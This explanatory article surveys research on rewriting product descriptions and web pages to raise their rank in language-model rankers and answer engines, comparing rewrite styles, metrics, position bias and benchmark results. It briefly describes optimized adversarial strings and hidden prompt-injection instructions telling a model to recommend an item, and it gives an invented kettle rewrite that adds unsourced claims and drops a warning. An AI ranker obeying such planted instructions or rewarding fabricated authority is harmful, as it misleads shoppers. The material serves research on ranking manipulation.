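# Content-rewriting attacks on language-model rankers: effects on ranking, and whether gains reflect quality or exploitation

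## What is a content-rewriting attack on a language-model ranker?

A content-rewriting attack is an edit that an author makes to their own text so that a language model will rank it higher. The author is usually a seller or publisher, and the text may be a product description or all or part of a web page. The model is part of a shopping assistant or search service that picks a few candidates for a user. The edited text is ordinary readable prose, perhaps smoother, more confident or better laid out than before, with no garbled characters or commands to the model. Partly for that reason, researchers disagree about whether to call this an attack.

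The practice comes from search engine optimization (SEO), the trade of adjusting web pages so that search engines rank them well. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to services that answer questions in prose and cite their sources. They called it generative engine optimization (GEO), which means editing one's own content so that a system built on a language model shows, cites or ranks it more prominently. Their paper, which first circulated in November 2023 and appeared at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2024, supplied most of the rewriting styles that later researchers have tested. They also claimed visibility gains of "up to 40%", a figure that depends heavily on how one measures visibility.

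### From a query to a ranked list

The process starts with a query, such as "kettle for a small flat". A retrieval step, often a conventional search engine, collects a handful of candidate texts. A language model, called the ranker, then reads the query and ranks the candidates. The target is the candidate whose text the author rewrites, while its competitors stay unchanged. In many services, a model then writes an answer from the highest-ranked candidates. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, also includes an initial step in which the service decides whether to search at all. Authors generally don't know which other documents the service retrieved or how the ranker scored their own.

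Experiments reproduce only part of the pipeline, and which part varies. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest setup. Its prompt contains a request for a type of product, then up to ten names and descriptions, then a reminder that the user will probably choose whatever comes first. The ranker returns the whole list from best to worst. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave a model ten product descriptions, asked for the best five with a reason for each, and used the order in which the model cited the products as the ranking. Aggarwal and colleagues passed the top five Google results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote an answer with citations. This produced no ranked list, so they measured how much of the answer each source supplied. A style that gets a page more words in an answer may not move a product up a list, which accounts for some of the later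 disagreement.

In all three cases, the set of candidates stays fixed while the text changes. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) calls this the field's standard protocol, because it separates the effect of the edit from changes in what the search step returns. However, such experiments cannot show whether the service would have found the page at all. Martinez emphasizes this limitation and reports that rewrites aimed at winning citations can make a page harder to retrieve.

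In the basic version of these experiments, the author cannot test a draft against the ranker and does not know the user's exact words. The author gives the original text to a second language model, the rewriter, with a short instruction about style, and publishes the result. Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the rewriter. Puerto and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and Nimase and colleagues followed them in using the same model. Each text takes one call to an inexpensive model, so any shop with a catalogue could rewrite every description in it.

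### The styles

A single-style rewrite applies one transformation. Aggarwal and colleagues proposed nine:

- Fluency: the rewriter repairs grammar and makes each sentence lead into the next.
- Simple language: plainer words and shorter sentences replace difficult ones.
- Authoritative tone: confident, persuasive phrasing replaces neutral phrasing.
- Technical terms: specialist vocabulary goes in wherever the subject allows it.
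- Unique words: rarer words take the place of common ones.
- Statistics: figures take the place of qualitative statements.
- Quotations: the rewriter inserts remarks from credible people or organisations.
- Citations: the rewriter attaches references to credible sources.
- Keyword stuffing: words from the expected query go into the text, as in old-fashioned SEO.

Later work added headings, bullets and bold type, which break prose into labelled pieces so that a reader or a model can find each fact quickly.

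Only some of these styles can leave the facts unchanged. Aggarwal and colleagues noted that keyword stuffing, citations and quotations may need extra content, and counted the other six as changes of presentation. Statistics are among those six, but in one of their own examples, the rewriter took a sentence with no figures about robots disrupting work and added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade". They present the example as adding no substantial new information, but the figure is a new and precise factual claim. Martinez observes that nothing in the experiment required added statistics or references to meet a strong standard of truth.

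Some later prompts are stricter. The citation prompt in *AgenticGEO* (2026) tells the rewriter to add about five or six verifiable references without inventing any or making new claims, and the quotation prompt forbids invented quotes. The output may still contain fabrications, because a rewriter given only the source text would have to recall the references from its training, and language models are known to make references up.

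### The composite rewrite

An author selling a product can combine several styles in one rewrite. Aggarwal and colleagues tried their strongest styles in pairs. Puerto and colleagues later combined more of them in a composite rewrite, which applies several transformations at once. They call their version Content Improvement and describe it as a combination of seven styles: authoritative tone, statistics, citations, fluency, unique words, simple language and quotations.

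The published prompt is narrower than that description. It calls for fluent, authoritative and persuasive text, in clear language and with some structure, "without altering the core content". It also calls for statements assertive enough to make the reader think the text is a more valuable source than others. It does not mention statistics, quotations or citations. In the paper's example, a plain list of features for a gaming keyboard becomes a set of bold headings such as "Unmatched Performance and Durability", with sales copy underneath. Results for Content Improvement are therefore mostly evidence about confident tone combined with layout, and should not count as evidence about added references or statistics.

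The prompt's instructions can also conflict, because the rewriter must preserve the original meaning while sounding more certain than the original. A sentence such as "the jar holds 1.5 litres" poses no problem, but in "most users found it quiet" the hedge is part of the meaning.

Puerto and colleagues introduced another method, LLM Guidance, in which the rewriter produces a short structured summary for language models and places it before the original text. The original wording is unchanged, so this is more an addition than a rewrite, but researchers usually test it alongside the other methods.

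### One description, before and after

Take an invented product. The seller's original description is plain:

> The Harlow kettle holds 1.7 litres and boils a full load in about six minutes. It has a steel body and a plastic lid. It switches off when the water boils. The outside gets hot. It comes with a two-year warranty.

A rewriter that combined the composite style with an added statistic might return this:

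> **The Harlow Kettle: Built to Last**
>
> - Capacity: 1.7 litres, boiled in under six minutes
> - Safety: switches off automatically at the boil
> - Construction: robust steel body
> - Warranty: two years
>
> Kitchen experts regard the Harlow as the definitive choice for busy households, and 92% of owners would buy it again.

| Edit | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sentences become labelled bullets | Changes layout only |
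| "When the water boils" becomes "automatically at the boil" | Changes wording only |
| "About six minutes" becomes "under six minutes" | Strengthens a claim |
| "Steel" becomes "robust steel", under the title "Built to Last" | Adds a claim about durability |
| "Kitchen experts regard the Harlow as the definitive choice" | Adds a claim and names no expert |
| "92% of owners would buy it again" | Adds a claim with no source |
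| The hot outside and the plastic lid disappear | Removes a warning and a fact |

The bullets help a buyer a little by making the capacity and the warranty easier to find. The removal of the hot-surface warning, in the last row, is the easiest change to miss. Nothing in the new text contradicts the warning, and someone who saw only the new version wouldn't know there had been one.

Real outputs tend to be less blatant. Nimase and colleagues give an example in which a description of a Tefal blender is rewritten in an authoritative style. The rewrite keeps the 1,200-watt motor, the three pre-set modes and the 1.5-litre jar, but a blender that was "ideal for families" is now "the ultimate choice for families", and a "durable" jar now ensures "exceptional durability". It is hard to say whether those phrases strengthen a claim or only make it more emphatic, since no buyer could check either version.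 The authoritative style may make stronger claims elsewhere. The original 2023 prompt asked for guarantee-style claims, but Nimase and colleagues left that request out of theirs, and they warn that their rewrites may be milder as a result.

### Optimized strings and hidden instructions

Rewriting an item's description is one of several ways to change its rank. Another is to append an optimized string to the description. An algorithm with access to the ranker's internal weights searches for a short sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) that raises the item's rank. The result often reads as gibberish, although some versions of the attack produce more readable text that is slightly less effective.

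A seller can also hide an instruction in an item's text that tells the model to recommend the item. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives the operator's instructions and the seller's text in the same input and may not keep them apart.

A stylistic rewrite uses neither device, so any influence it has comes through words that a human reader could also find persuasive or useful. The distinction is not perfectly clear, though. Nimase and colleagues also test a search method that drafts short pieces of product copy, tries each one on the ranker and keeps the best. The winning snippet can read like any advertisement. Unlike with a stylistic rewrite, the author finds the snippet through repeated feedback from the ranker and adds it to an otherwise unchanged description.

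### Where, how and to what end

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Last Choice*, sort such edits more systematically by giving each one three labels: layer, action and signal. The layer is the part of the source that changes: surface wording, information content, document structure, attribution, content addressed to the model, or images and sound. The action is the type of change made: insert, delete, substitute, rephrase, reorder, compress or restructure. The signal is the cue meant to influence the model, such as apparent authority, supporting evidence, a closer match to the query, or the prominence of a useful fact.

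| Edit | Layer | Action | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative phrasing | Surface wording | Rephrase | Authority |
| Added citation | Attribution | Insert | Authority, evidence support |
| Opening summary and lists | Document structure, possibly content | Restructure, insert | Prominence, ease of extraction |
| Optimized string | Surface wording | Insert | Unspecified |
| Hidden instruction | Content addressed to the model | Insert | Control of the model |

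Under the labeling rules, a sentence that merely sounds more confident has changed only in surface wording. If it also makes a stronger factual claim, the annotator must record a change in information content as well. Deleting a caveat is a content change, even if the remaining text reads smoothly. In the kettle example, "under six minutes" and the missing caveat about the hot surface are therefore content edits, even though a prompt that asked only for style might produce both.

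The signal describes what an edit targets, and Wen and colleagues insist that nobody should infer it from a successful result. An "evidence support" label does not mean that the evidence is sound, because a fabricated reference and a real one get the same three labels. The scheme describes edits well, but telling honest edits from dishonest ones takes a separate check against the facts. It is also still a proposal, and the entries in the table are Wen and colleagues' own reading of earlier methods. They have not yet reported whether independent annotators would agree.

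They also state the author's problem as a formula. Let *q* be the user's request, *x* the original text and *r*(*x*) an edited version. The author looks for the edit that maximizes *J*(*q*, *r*(*x*)), the expected visibility of the text, where *r*(*x*) must belong to *C*(*x*), the set of versions that the rules permit. Much of the disagreement over rewriting is about *C*(*x*). Even with the same ranker, a seller who may invent a customer survey has many more possible edits than one who may only rearrange true statements. If a benchmark doesn't define *C*(*x*) clearly, its scores partly reflect how much freedom each method had.

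### White-hat optimization or attack?

In SEO, "white hat" means methods that search engines accept and "black hat" means tricks. Puerto and colleagues consider stylistic rewriting white-hat because a writer changes only their own documents, whereas some black-hat methods push a competitor's page down. Aggarwal and colleagues similarly call their methods "non-adversarial", in contrast to work that promotes products with specially constructed text sequences.

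Nimase and colleagues test the same styles and also call them white-hat, but include them in a benchmark of ranking manipulation alongside optimized strings and automated search. They call a method white-hat if a model applies a fixed style without ever seeing the ranker, whether or not the resulting text is true. They write from the platform's perspective and worry about rankings that reflect "who manipulated it rather than which item fits the query". In that security sense, an attack is any input that an interested party shapes to change a system's output, so an honest rewrite can count as one.

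Other definitions depend on an edit's consequences or on the text itself. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) introduces a rewriting system, AutoGEO, and treats optimization as cooperative when it raises a page's visibility without making the search engine's answers less useful. Martinez would separate helpful from hostile edits by truthfulness, preservation of meaning, disclosure and the absence of hidden instructions, reasoning that both kinds reach the model by the same route.

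These definitions classify the kettle description differently. It is white-hat under both Puerto and colleagues' criterion and Nimase and colleagues' label, because the seller owns the page and never touched the ranker. Under Martinez's criteria, the bullets pass, but the invented 92% fails because it is untrue, and omitting the warning fails because it changes the meaning. Wen and colleagues similarly say of GEO in general that clearer text can help users, while apparent authority or unsupported claims can mislead them. A single call to a rewriter can produce both kinds of change in the same paragraph.

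## How is a gain in rank measured?

Researchers measure the effect of a rewrite in one of two ways. If the service writes an answer in prose, they compare how much of the answer draws on the target before and after the edit. If it ranks candidates, they count how many places the target has moved. The two methods can give different results for the same output. Studies that count places also differ in their prompts, their choice of targets and the order in which the ranker reads the candidates, and these details can affect the result as much as the rewrite does.

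### Shares of an answer

The simplest measure that Aggarwal and colleagues use, word count, is the share of an answer's words that stand in sentences citing source *i*:

> *W*(*i*) = (sum of |*s*| over sentences citing *i*) / (sum of |*s*| over all sentences)

Here |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*. If a sentence cites several sources, they split its words equally.

Clicks on search results fall off steeply with rank, so a position-adjusted version gives more weight to earlier sentences:

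> *P*(*i*) = (sum of |*s*| × exp(−pos(*s*)/*N*) over sentences citing *i*) / (sum of |*s*| over all sentences)

In this formula, pos(*s*) is the sentence's position and *N* is the number of sentences in the answer. In a five-sentence answer, each sentence counts for about 82% as much as the one before it, and the last counts for about 45% as much as the first. The scores are then rescaled so that the scores of all sources in an answer add up to 1.

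Which product is more visible can depend on the measure. Suppose an answer has five sentences of 20 words each. The first sentence cites kettle A, the second cites B, the third cites C, and the last two cite D. By word count, D has 40% of the answer and A has 20%. After the position adjustment, A and D each have about 29%. By order of first citation, A comes first and D comes fourth.

Aggarwal and colleagues added a third measure, subjective impression, for which GPT-3.5 scored each citation on seven qualities, including its relevance and how likely a user was to click it. The raw scores were poorly calibrated, so the researchers rescaled them to have the same mean and variance as the position-adjusted word count. Martinez points out that GPT-3.5 came from the same model family as the model that wrote the answers.

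### Places in a list

Puerto and colleagues use citation rank, the position of a document in the order in which the answer cites its sources. The improvement is a simple difference:

> citation-rank improvement = citation rank before − citation rank after

A positive number means the model now cites the document earlier. The change is averaged over all the queries in a domain, and a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the upward moves outweigh the downward ones, considering both their number and their size.

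Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, apply the same subtraction to a full ranking. They collected 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods and matched each with ten Amazon listings. For testing, they fixed 2,000 pairs of a request and a randomly drawn target:

> mean rank improvement = (sum of (rank before − rank after) over all pairs) / 2,000

Each pair contributes between −9 and +9 places. The study uses rank because earlier research links it to sales. Shoppers look at and click higher results more often, and a seller gets fewer clicks for each competitor listed above it. The study acknowledges that a better rank does not show that the shopper is better off. Its ranking prompt tells the model to rank descriptions that look manipulative lower, so the scores already include the effect of a simple defence. Rerunning some of the tests with different random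 seeds and temperatures moved the averages by up to 0.17 places, so differences of a tenth of a place are hard to interpret.

Nimase and colleagues divide the gain by the largest move that the list allows. This gives the normalized rank gain (NRG):

> NRG = (median rank before − median rank after) / (*L* − 1)

*L* is the number of items in the list, and the ranks are medians over repeated runs. A target that moves from rank 7 to rank 4 in a list of ten gains 3 places, so its NRG is 3/9, or 0.33. A move from last to first scores 1, no change scores 0, and a fall scores below 0.

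Their second measure, Promote@0.1, is the share of targets that were outside the top 10% of the list before the edit and inside it afterwards. None of their lists has more than ten items, so the top 10% is only first place, and the target that climbed from 7 to 4 does not count as promoted. About 9% of targets were already first with their original text. Promote@0.1 leaves those out, whereas a plain count of targets that finish first would include them as gains from the rewrite.

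Very different patterns can produce the same average NRG. In lists of ten, an average of 0.1 could mean that nearly every target rose by one place, or that one target in ten jumped from last to first while the rest did not move. If targets start evenly spread over the ten places, the average also cannot exceed 0.5, even if every rewrite takes its target to the top, because items that start near the top have little room to rise.

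Bagga and colleagues' lists all have ten items, so dividing their results by nine puts them on the NRG scale. The experiments still aren't equivalent. Bagga and colleagues' requests average about 59 words and often mention budgets, past disappointments and required features, whereas Nimase and colleagues use only "I am looking for a" followed by a product type. With so little in the request to match against, a ranker may rely more on how the descriptions are written.

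### The "up to 40%" figure

The best-known number in the field is a gain of about 41% in position-adjusted word count, which Aggarwal and colleagues report relative to the starting value. In their main test, the target source began with an average of 19.3% of the answer, close to the 20% it would have if five sources shared the answer equally. After the rewriter added quotations, its share was 27.2%, a rise of 7.9 percentage points.

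Every target was already among the five pages in the model's context, and a rewrite could neither bring a page into the context nor push it out. The experiment therefore simulated only the last stage of a search service. Because the five shares add up to 1, whatever the target gains, the other four pages lose. The 40% gain does not mean that 40% more people will visit a page, or that a search engine is 40% more likely to find it. Martinez complains that marketers often present the result as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT.

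Aggarwal and colleagues also tested some rewrites on Perplexity, a commercial answer service, and reported gains of up to 22% in position-adjusted word count and 37% in subjective impression. However, Martinez notes that the test covered 200 examples and that the researchers uploaded the texts as files. Perplexity therefore did not have to find the pages on the web.

Puerto and colleagues argue that word count does not show which source the model ranks highest, because a model can cite a product first and describe it briefly, then write a long paragraph about a lower-ranked one. This matters most for product recommendations, where the user wants to know what to buy. They attribute the gap between their weak results and the earlier strong ones to this difference in measures.

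Their account of the earlier data is less convincing. They write that the position-adjusted scores show a general decrease, which would imply that the rewrites do not generally improve citation rank. Those scores are lower than the plain word-count scores, but by at most 0.7 points. Eight of the nine styles still beat the unedited baseline after the adjustment, and the 40% figure is also position-adjusted. The adjusted score combines length and order, so it can't show whether the model cited the rewritten page earlier, but it gives no sign that position got worse. The two experiments also used different models, tasks and numbers of documents, and nobody has varied these one at a time to see how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

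### Position bias

A ranker may favour a candidate because of its position in the input, regardless of its text. Puerto and colleagues measured this position bias by moving the target, with its text unchanged, to a chosen place among the documents given to the model. With GPT-4o-mini as the ranker, a retail product placed first gained 2.77 places in citation rank on average, far more than any rewrite achieved in the same tests. A product placed second gained 1.78 places, third 0.67 and fourth almost none, while a product placed tenth lost 0.78. The effect was smaller with Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a retail product placed first gained 1.61 places. The products had been in no particular order, so an early position was not evidence of a better match.

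Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO still matters, because a page that the search engine ranks highly will probably appear early in the model's context. This conclusion goes beyond their experiment, in which they moved the documents by hand. To benefit in practice, a seller first has to reach a higher search rank, and the service has to keep the search order when it builds the prompt.

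If a researcher gives the ranker the original list in one order and the edited list in another, the target's change of position can affect its rank more than the edit does. Using the same order for both removes that problem, but the measured gain then depends on the target's position in the input. A product listed first may already rank at the top, which leaves it no room to rise. Jin and colleagues (2026), whose CORE attack Martinez reviews, always placed the target last, which probably left it more room to rise than a shuffled order would have.

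### Scoring a rewrite step by step

Nimase and colleagues designed their protocol to remove as many of these accidents as they could. It works as follows:

1. They take 83 lists of seven to ten items from five datasets. Every item serves once as the target, which gives 729 targets.
2. The ranker orders the original list ten times, each time with the candidates shuffled into a different random order. It always picks its most probable next token, so random sampling adds no noise. If the ranker leaves the target out, the target gets a rank one below last place.
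3. They take the median of the target's ten ranks.
4. They replace the target's description with the edited version and repeat the process with the same ten orders, so that each edited run has an original run to match.
5. They calculate the NRG for each target, average within each dataset, and then average the five datasets with equal weight.
6. To estimate uncertainty, they resample whole lists 5,000 times and recalculate the average each time.
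7. When they compare methods with each other, they apply the Holm correction, which allows for the number of comparisons.

Taking the median makes first place fairly hard to reach. With ten runs, a target has a median rank of 1 only if it came first in at least six of the ten orders, so a target that comes first only when it appears near the start of the prompt won't qualify.

Using every item as a target prevents anyone from making a method look better by choosing easy cases. Weighting the datasets equally keeps a large dataset from dominating the average. Ragroll, a product collection, contributes 399 of the 729 targets, or 55%. RAF, an optimized-string attack, does well on Ragroll and poorly on some of the other datasets, so its average NRG is 0.026 when datasets count equally and 0.097 when targets do. Both averages are correct, but the larger one mainly reflects RAF's results on Ragroll.

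The confidence intervals come from resampling whole lists, because the targets within a list aren't independent. They share a query, a set of competitors and an original ranking, so ten targets from one list of blenders provide less evidence than ten targets from ten different lists. Resampling targets individually would make the intervals too narrow. One dataset has only three lists and another has only four, so their individual results are rough.

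The comparison covers 24 variants of the methods, which makes 276 pairs. Even if all the variants were equally good, a 5% significance threshold would flag about 14 pairs as different. The Holm correction guards against these chance findings. It sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/276, the next with 0.05/275 and so on, stopping at the first failure. After the correction, 160 of the 276 pairs differed significantly. The best automated search method beat the composite rewrite by 0.054 NRG, and the 95% confidence interval for that gap excluded zero, but the gap was not significant after the correction.

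The design is careful by the standards of the field, but it tests a narrow situation. The lists are short and in English, and the main ranker is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The protocol makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it doesn't show how large the gains would be on a current commercial system.

### The same texts under two scripts

Nimase and colleagues also tested how much the evaluation script matters. They took texts produced by StealthRank, an attack that appends an optimized string to a description, and scored the same texts twice on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, once with the script that StealthRank's developers had released and once with the shared protocol.

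| Dataset | Targets | NRG under StealthRank's script | NRG under the shared protocol | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STSData | 30 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Ragroll | 399 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| LLM Rank Optimizer | 40 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Sample from Puerto and colleagues | 60 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| RewriteToRank | 200 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Mean of the five datasets | | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

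The mean fell to a fifth of its original value. On STSData, where every list has ten items, an apparent gain of nearly four places shrank to about a quarter of a place.

The scripts differed in at least four ways. StealthRank's script wrapped the prompt in the chat template of an older model, Llama 2, and it formatted the product list and worded the query differently. Only the shared protocol took the median over ten shuffled orders. Nimase and colleagues did not test these factors separately, so it is unclear which of them caused the drop.

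The result may also not fully apply to rewriting. An optimized string is tuned to a particular prompt and may lose its power when the prompt changes, in which case part of the drop reflects a fragile attack rather than a faulty measurement. A stylistic rewrite has no such tuning and might keep more of its gain. Nimase and colleagues measured the five-fold figure on StealthRank and did not run the same before-and-after test on rewrites. Their warning against comparing gains across scripts still seems right for rewrites, since template, wording and order affect the ranker whatever kind of text it reads.

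### What a fixed candidate list leaves out

All the measures so far assume that the target is among the candidates. Bagga and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for online shopping because large stores usually retrieve products with specialized systems and use a language model only to reorder the shortlist.

Martinez shows what such a test leaves out by writing the chance of a citation as a product of probabilities:

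> P(cited) = P(the service searches) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

Experiments with a fixed list estimate only the last term. Suppose a rewrite raises a page's chance of citation after retrieval from 40% to 50%, but lowers its chance of retrieval from 60% to 45%. If the service always searches, the overall chance of citation falls from 24% to 22.5%, even though a fixed-list test would show a clear gain. The first term can matter too. ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of repetitions in an audit by Schulte and colleagues (2026) that Martinez cites.

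In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a small search service to test the stages together. It searches 171,003 web documents, which they gathered by running 2,700 queries through Google. They found that none of four earlier benchmarks, including those of Aggarwal and colleagues and Puerto and colleagues, ran retrieval or reranking.

Kim and colleagues retrieve passages with BM25, which scores a text by the query words it contains. They apply it separately to passages of the body text and to the page's title, summary, headings and machine-readable labels. They combine the results by adding 1/(κ + rank) for each part, where κ is a constant, so a passage does well if several parts of the page rank highly. A cross-encoder, a smaller model that scores each query-passage pair separately, then reorders the candidates. Finally, a language model writes an answer from the top-ranked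 passages and cites them.

Each test starts by running a query and choosing a target at random from the documents that reached the final model. The rewriter edits the target without seeing the query. The new version is then put back into the collection, the query is run again, and what happens at each stage is recorded.

Rewriting only the body text did harm on average. Martinez reports that the share of targets among the top 20 retrieved results fell by about 9%, the share in the top 10 after reranking by 16%, and final citations by 6%. Kim and colleagues found that structural information, such as titles and headings, limited the damage at the retrieval stage, while informative body text mattered more for reranking and for the answer. They conclude that an author must tailor edits to each stage.

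The retrieval loss probably occurs because BM25 depends on exact words. If a rewriter replaces "kettle for a small flat" with "compact boiling solution", a language model may rank the page higher, but BM25 may no longer match it to the query. A service that retrieves by meaning might penalize this less, so the size of the loss probably depends on the retriever.

The choice of targets also affects the result. Every target had already reached the final model, so its presence at the earlier stages could fall but not improve. The test is good at detecting rewrites that make a successful page drop out before the final model, but it cannot show whether the same rewrite would help a page that the search step had been missing, which is the situation many small sellers are in.

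### Unequal freedom to edit

Two methods tested with the same ranker, list and script may still differ in what they are allowed to change. Wen and colleagues give the example of one method that can only append a short sequence and another that can rewrite the whole page. If the second scores higher, the reason may be a better technique or only that it was allowed to change more of the page.

This affects how to read some of Nimase and colleagues' comparisons. Their optimized-string attacks can only add text to the end of a description, while the stylistic rewrites can replace all of it. Nimase and colleagues conclude that more access does not make an attack stronger when the attacker doesn't know the deployed prompt, but the methods with the most access also had the least freedom to edit. That freedom can't fully explain the differences in gain, because the automated search method also only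 appends text and had the highest average gain. However, it could test its drafts on the ranker under the real prompt. To their credit, Nimase and colleagues rank the three groups of methods separately and compare across them only to ask about access.

Studies of stylistic rewriting also differ in what they allow rewriters to do. Bagga and colleagues require their rewriters to stay factual, while Aggarwal and colleagues set no strong factuality requirement, so the gains in the two studies would not be directly comparable even with the same ranker and lists.

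Wen and colleagues propose holding the source texts, rewriter, ranker and editing rules constant when comparing styles. To compare search algorithms, researchers would also give each one equal feedback from the ranker and an equal computing budget, including any earlier training. They would report how many edits obeyed the rules alongside the gain in visibility, and decide before the test how to score edits that broke them. For example, if the rules allowed only reordering, a kettle description that lost its warning about the hot surface would count as a failure, even if it rose three places.

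## How much do single and combined stylistic rewrites change the ranking?

In lists of about ten items, the average effect of a stylistic rewrite has ranged from a rise of about two and a half places to a fall of more than two. This range excludes one prompt that researchers included because they expected it to fail. Most rewrites moved the text by no more than one place on average. The same style can help with one ranker and hurt with another, so a claim such as "an authoritative tone raises your rank" means little unless we know which model ranked the texts and which model rewrote them.

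### Three experiments, in places gained

Puerto and colleagues tested ten rewriting methods in six domains. Three are product searches, with 500 queries about Amazon goods, 436 about video games and 249 about books. The other three are sets of questions, with 300 general web queries, 294 about news events and 142 about debated topics. For each query, GPT-4o-mini rewrote one randomly chosen document. The rankers were GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024.

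Nimase and colleagues applied the same ten methods, with the same rewriter, to their 729 targets. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini ranked the results. These four language models also date from 2024, and the first three are small and open.

Bagga and colleagues used five newer rankers, all from 2025: Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. These models also served as rewriters, along with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini. In the first test, each rewriter received a one-sentence prompt to optimize the description so that a language model would be more likely to rank it above similar products. In the second, GPT-4.1 rewrote the same 2,000 targets under fifteen longer prompts, each with its own rule of thumb about good product copy.

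The table gives average gains in ranking places. The "retail" columns come from Puerto and colleagues, the "mixed lists" columns from Nimase and colleagues, and the "long requests" columns from Bagga and colleagues, with GPT-4.1 as the rewriter. The sign ≈ marks approximate conversions from NRG, at nine places per unit. Some of the lists behind these values have only seven or eight items, so the conversion slightly overstates the real movement. In the retail columns, an asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

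| Rewrite | Retail: GPT-4o-mini | Retail: Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mixed lists: GPT-4o-mini | Mixed lists: Llama-3.1-8B | Mixed lists: Mistral-7B | Long requests: GPT-5 | Long requests: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.18* | −0.29 | ≈0.7 | ≈1.1 | ≈2.5 | – | – |
| LLM Guidance | 0.36* | −0.32 | ≈0.7 | ≈0.7 | ≈1.3 | – | – |
| Quotations | 0.06 | −0.50 | ≈0.6 | ≈0.9 | ≈1.6 | – | – |
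| Citations | −0.01 | −0.49 | ≈0.6 | ≈0.9 | ≈1.5 | – | – |
| Statistics | −0.07 | −0.82 | ≈0.4 | ≈0.8 | ≈1.3 | – | – |
| Authoritative tone | 0.11 | −0.53 | ≈0.4 | ≈0.7 | ≈0.9 | −1.40 | −0.07 |
| Technical terms | 0.05 | −0.45 | ≈0.1 | ≈0.2 | ≈0.2 | −0.36 | 0.22 |
| Unique words | 0.09 | −0.52 | ≈−0.1 | ≈0.2 | ≈0.0 | −0.62 | −0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.06 | −0.48 | ≈0.0 | ≈0.1 | ≈0.2 | −0.21 | 0.13 |
| Simple language | 0.03 | −0.43 | ≈0.0 | ≈−0.1 | ≈0.0 | – | – |
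| One-sentence request | – | – | – | – | – | −0.07 | 0.44 |

### Which single styles work

In the mixed lists, quotations, citations, statistics and an authoritative tone each raised the target on their own with all four language models. Fluency, simple language, technical terms and unique words each gained at most 0.03 NRG, or about a quarter of a place, with any model. With Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker, added quotations moved 15% of targets into first place, added citations moved 12%, and better fluency moved 3%.

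Three of the four styles that worked require adding quotations, references or figures, which GPT-4o-mini had to supply itself, given only the product description. Improving the prose without adding anything had almost no effect on the ranking. The fourth style, an authoritative tone, worked even though its prompt asks only for a change of manner, but a more confident sentence often makes a stronger claim too.

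Nimase and colleagues say the results for their four weak styles are consistent with Puerto and colleagues' finding that most methods are ineffective. The two studies agree about those four styles but not about the rest. For GPT-4o-mini in the retail domain, adding quotations, citations or statistics moved the target by at most 0.1 places. Adding statistics clearly lowered the target elsewhere, by 0.53 places on web questions and 0.80 places on debate questions. The largest gain from any single style was 0.32 places, for fluency on debate questions, and it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16 after correction).

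Puerto and colleagues report significant gains in only three of 54 combinations of method and domain with GPT-4o-mini as the ranker: the composite in retail, and LLM Guidance in retail and video games. The count of 54 covers nine methods and omits a tenth, technical terms, which appears in their results but produced no significant gain in any domain.

A method with a non-significant result may still have an effect. The composite also had average gains of 0.13 places in video games and 0.11 in books, where there were fewer queries than in retail. Gains that small would be hard to detect with a few hundred queries, and they would matter little to a seller even if they were real.

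The effects behind these averages varied a lot between products. When LLM Guidance added its summary to retail descriptions, 61.0% of targets kept their rank, 26.2% rose and 12.8% fell. The composite raised retail products by an average of 0.18 places, with a standard deviation of 1.09, about six times the average gain.

With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the ranker, no method produced a significant gain in any domain. This understates how badly the rewrites did, because Puerto and colleagues used a one-sided test that could detect only gains. In retail, all ten methods lowered the target's ranking on average. The authoritative style lowered it by 0.53 places, with a standard deviation of 1.29 over 500 queries. That average is about nine standard errors below zero, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance.

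The losses were also similar across very different styles. Nine of the ten were between 0.29 and 0.53 places, and only the statistics rewrite caused a larger loss. Simple language and unique words had nearly the same effect, so the losses more likely came from something all the rewrites share than from the styles themselves. One possibility is that GPT-4o-mini dropped details whenever it rewrote a listing.

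The type of task may matter too. Nimase and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), who found that language models weighing evidence on contested questions largely ignore stylistic features such as scientific references. Puerto and colleagues' results fit that finding, since no method gained significantly in any of their three question-answering domains with either ranker. A model answering a question can check which page contains the answer, but a model choosing among ten blenders, with no other information about the buyer, has much less besides the descriptions on which to base its choice.

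### The composite rewrite

The composite was the strongest stylistic method on three of the four language models that Nimase and colleagues tested, with an NRG of 0.125 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.279 on Mistral-7B and 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini. On Llama-3.1-8B, it also moved 22% of targets into first place, more than any other stylistic rewrite.

The composite's lead over the best single style is less secure. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% confidence intervals for the composite (0.091 to 0.157) and quotations (0.090 to 0.120) overlap. On GPT-4o-mini, the composite beat LLM Guidance by only 0.003, or about three hundredths of a place. On Qwen2.5-14B, it scored 0.104, below citations (0.144), quotations (0.143) and statistics (0.106). The composite was far ahead only on Mistral-7B.

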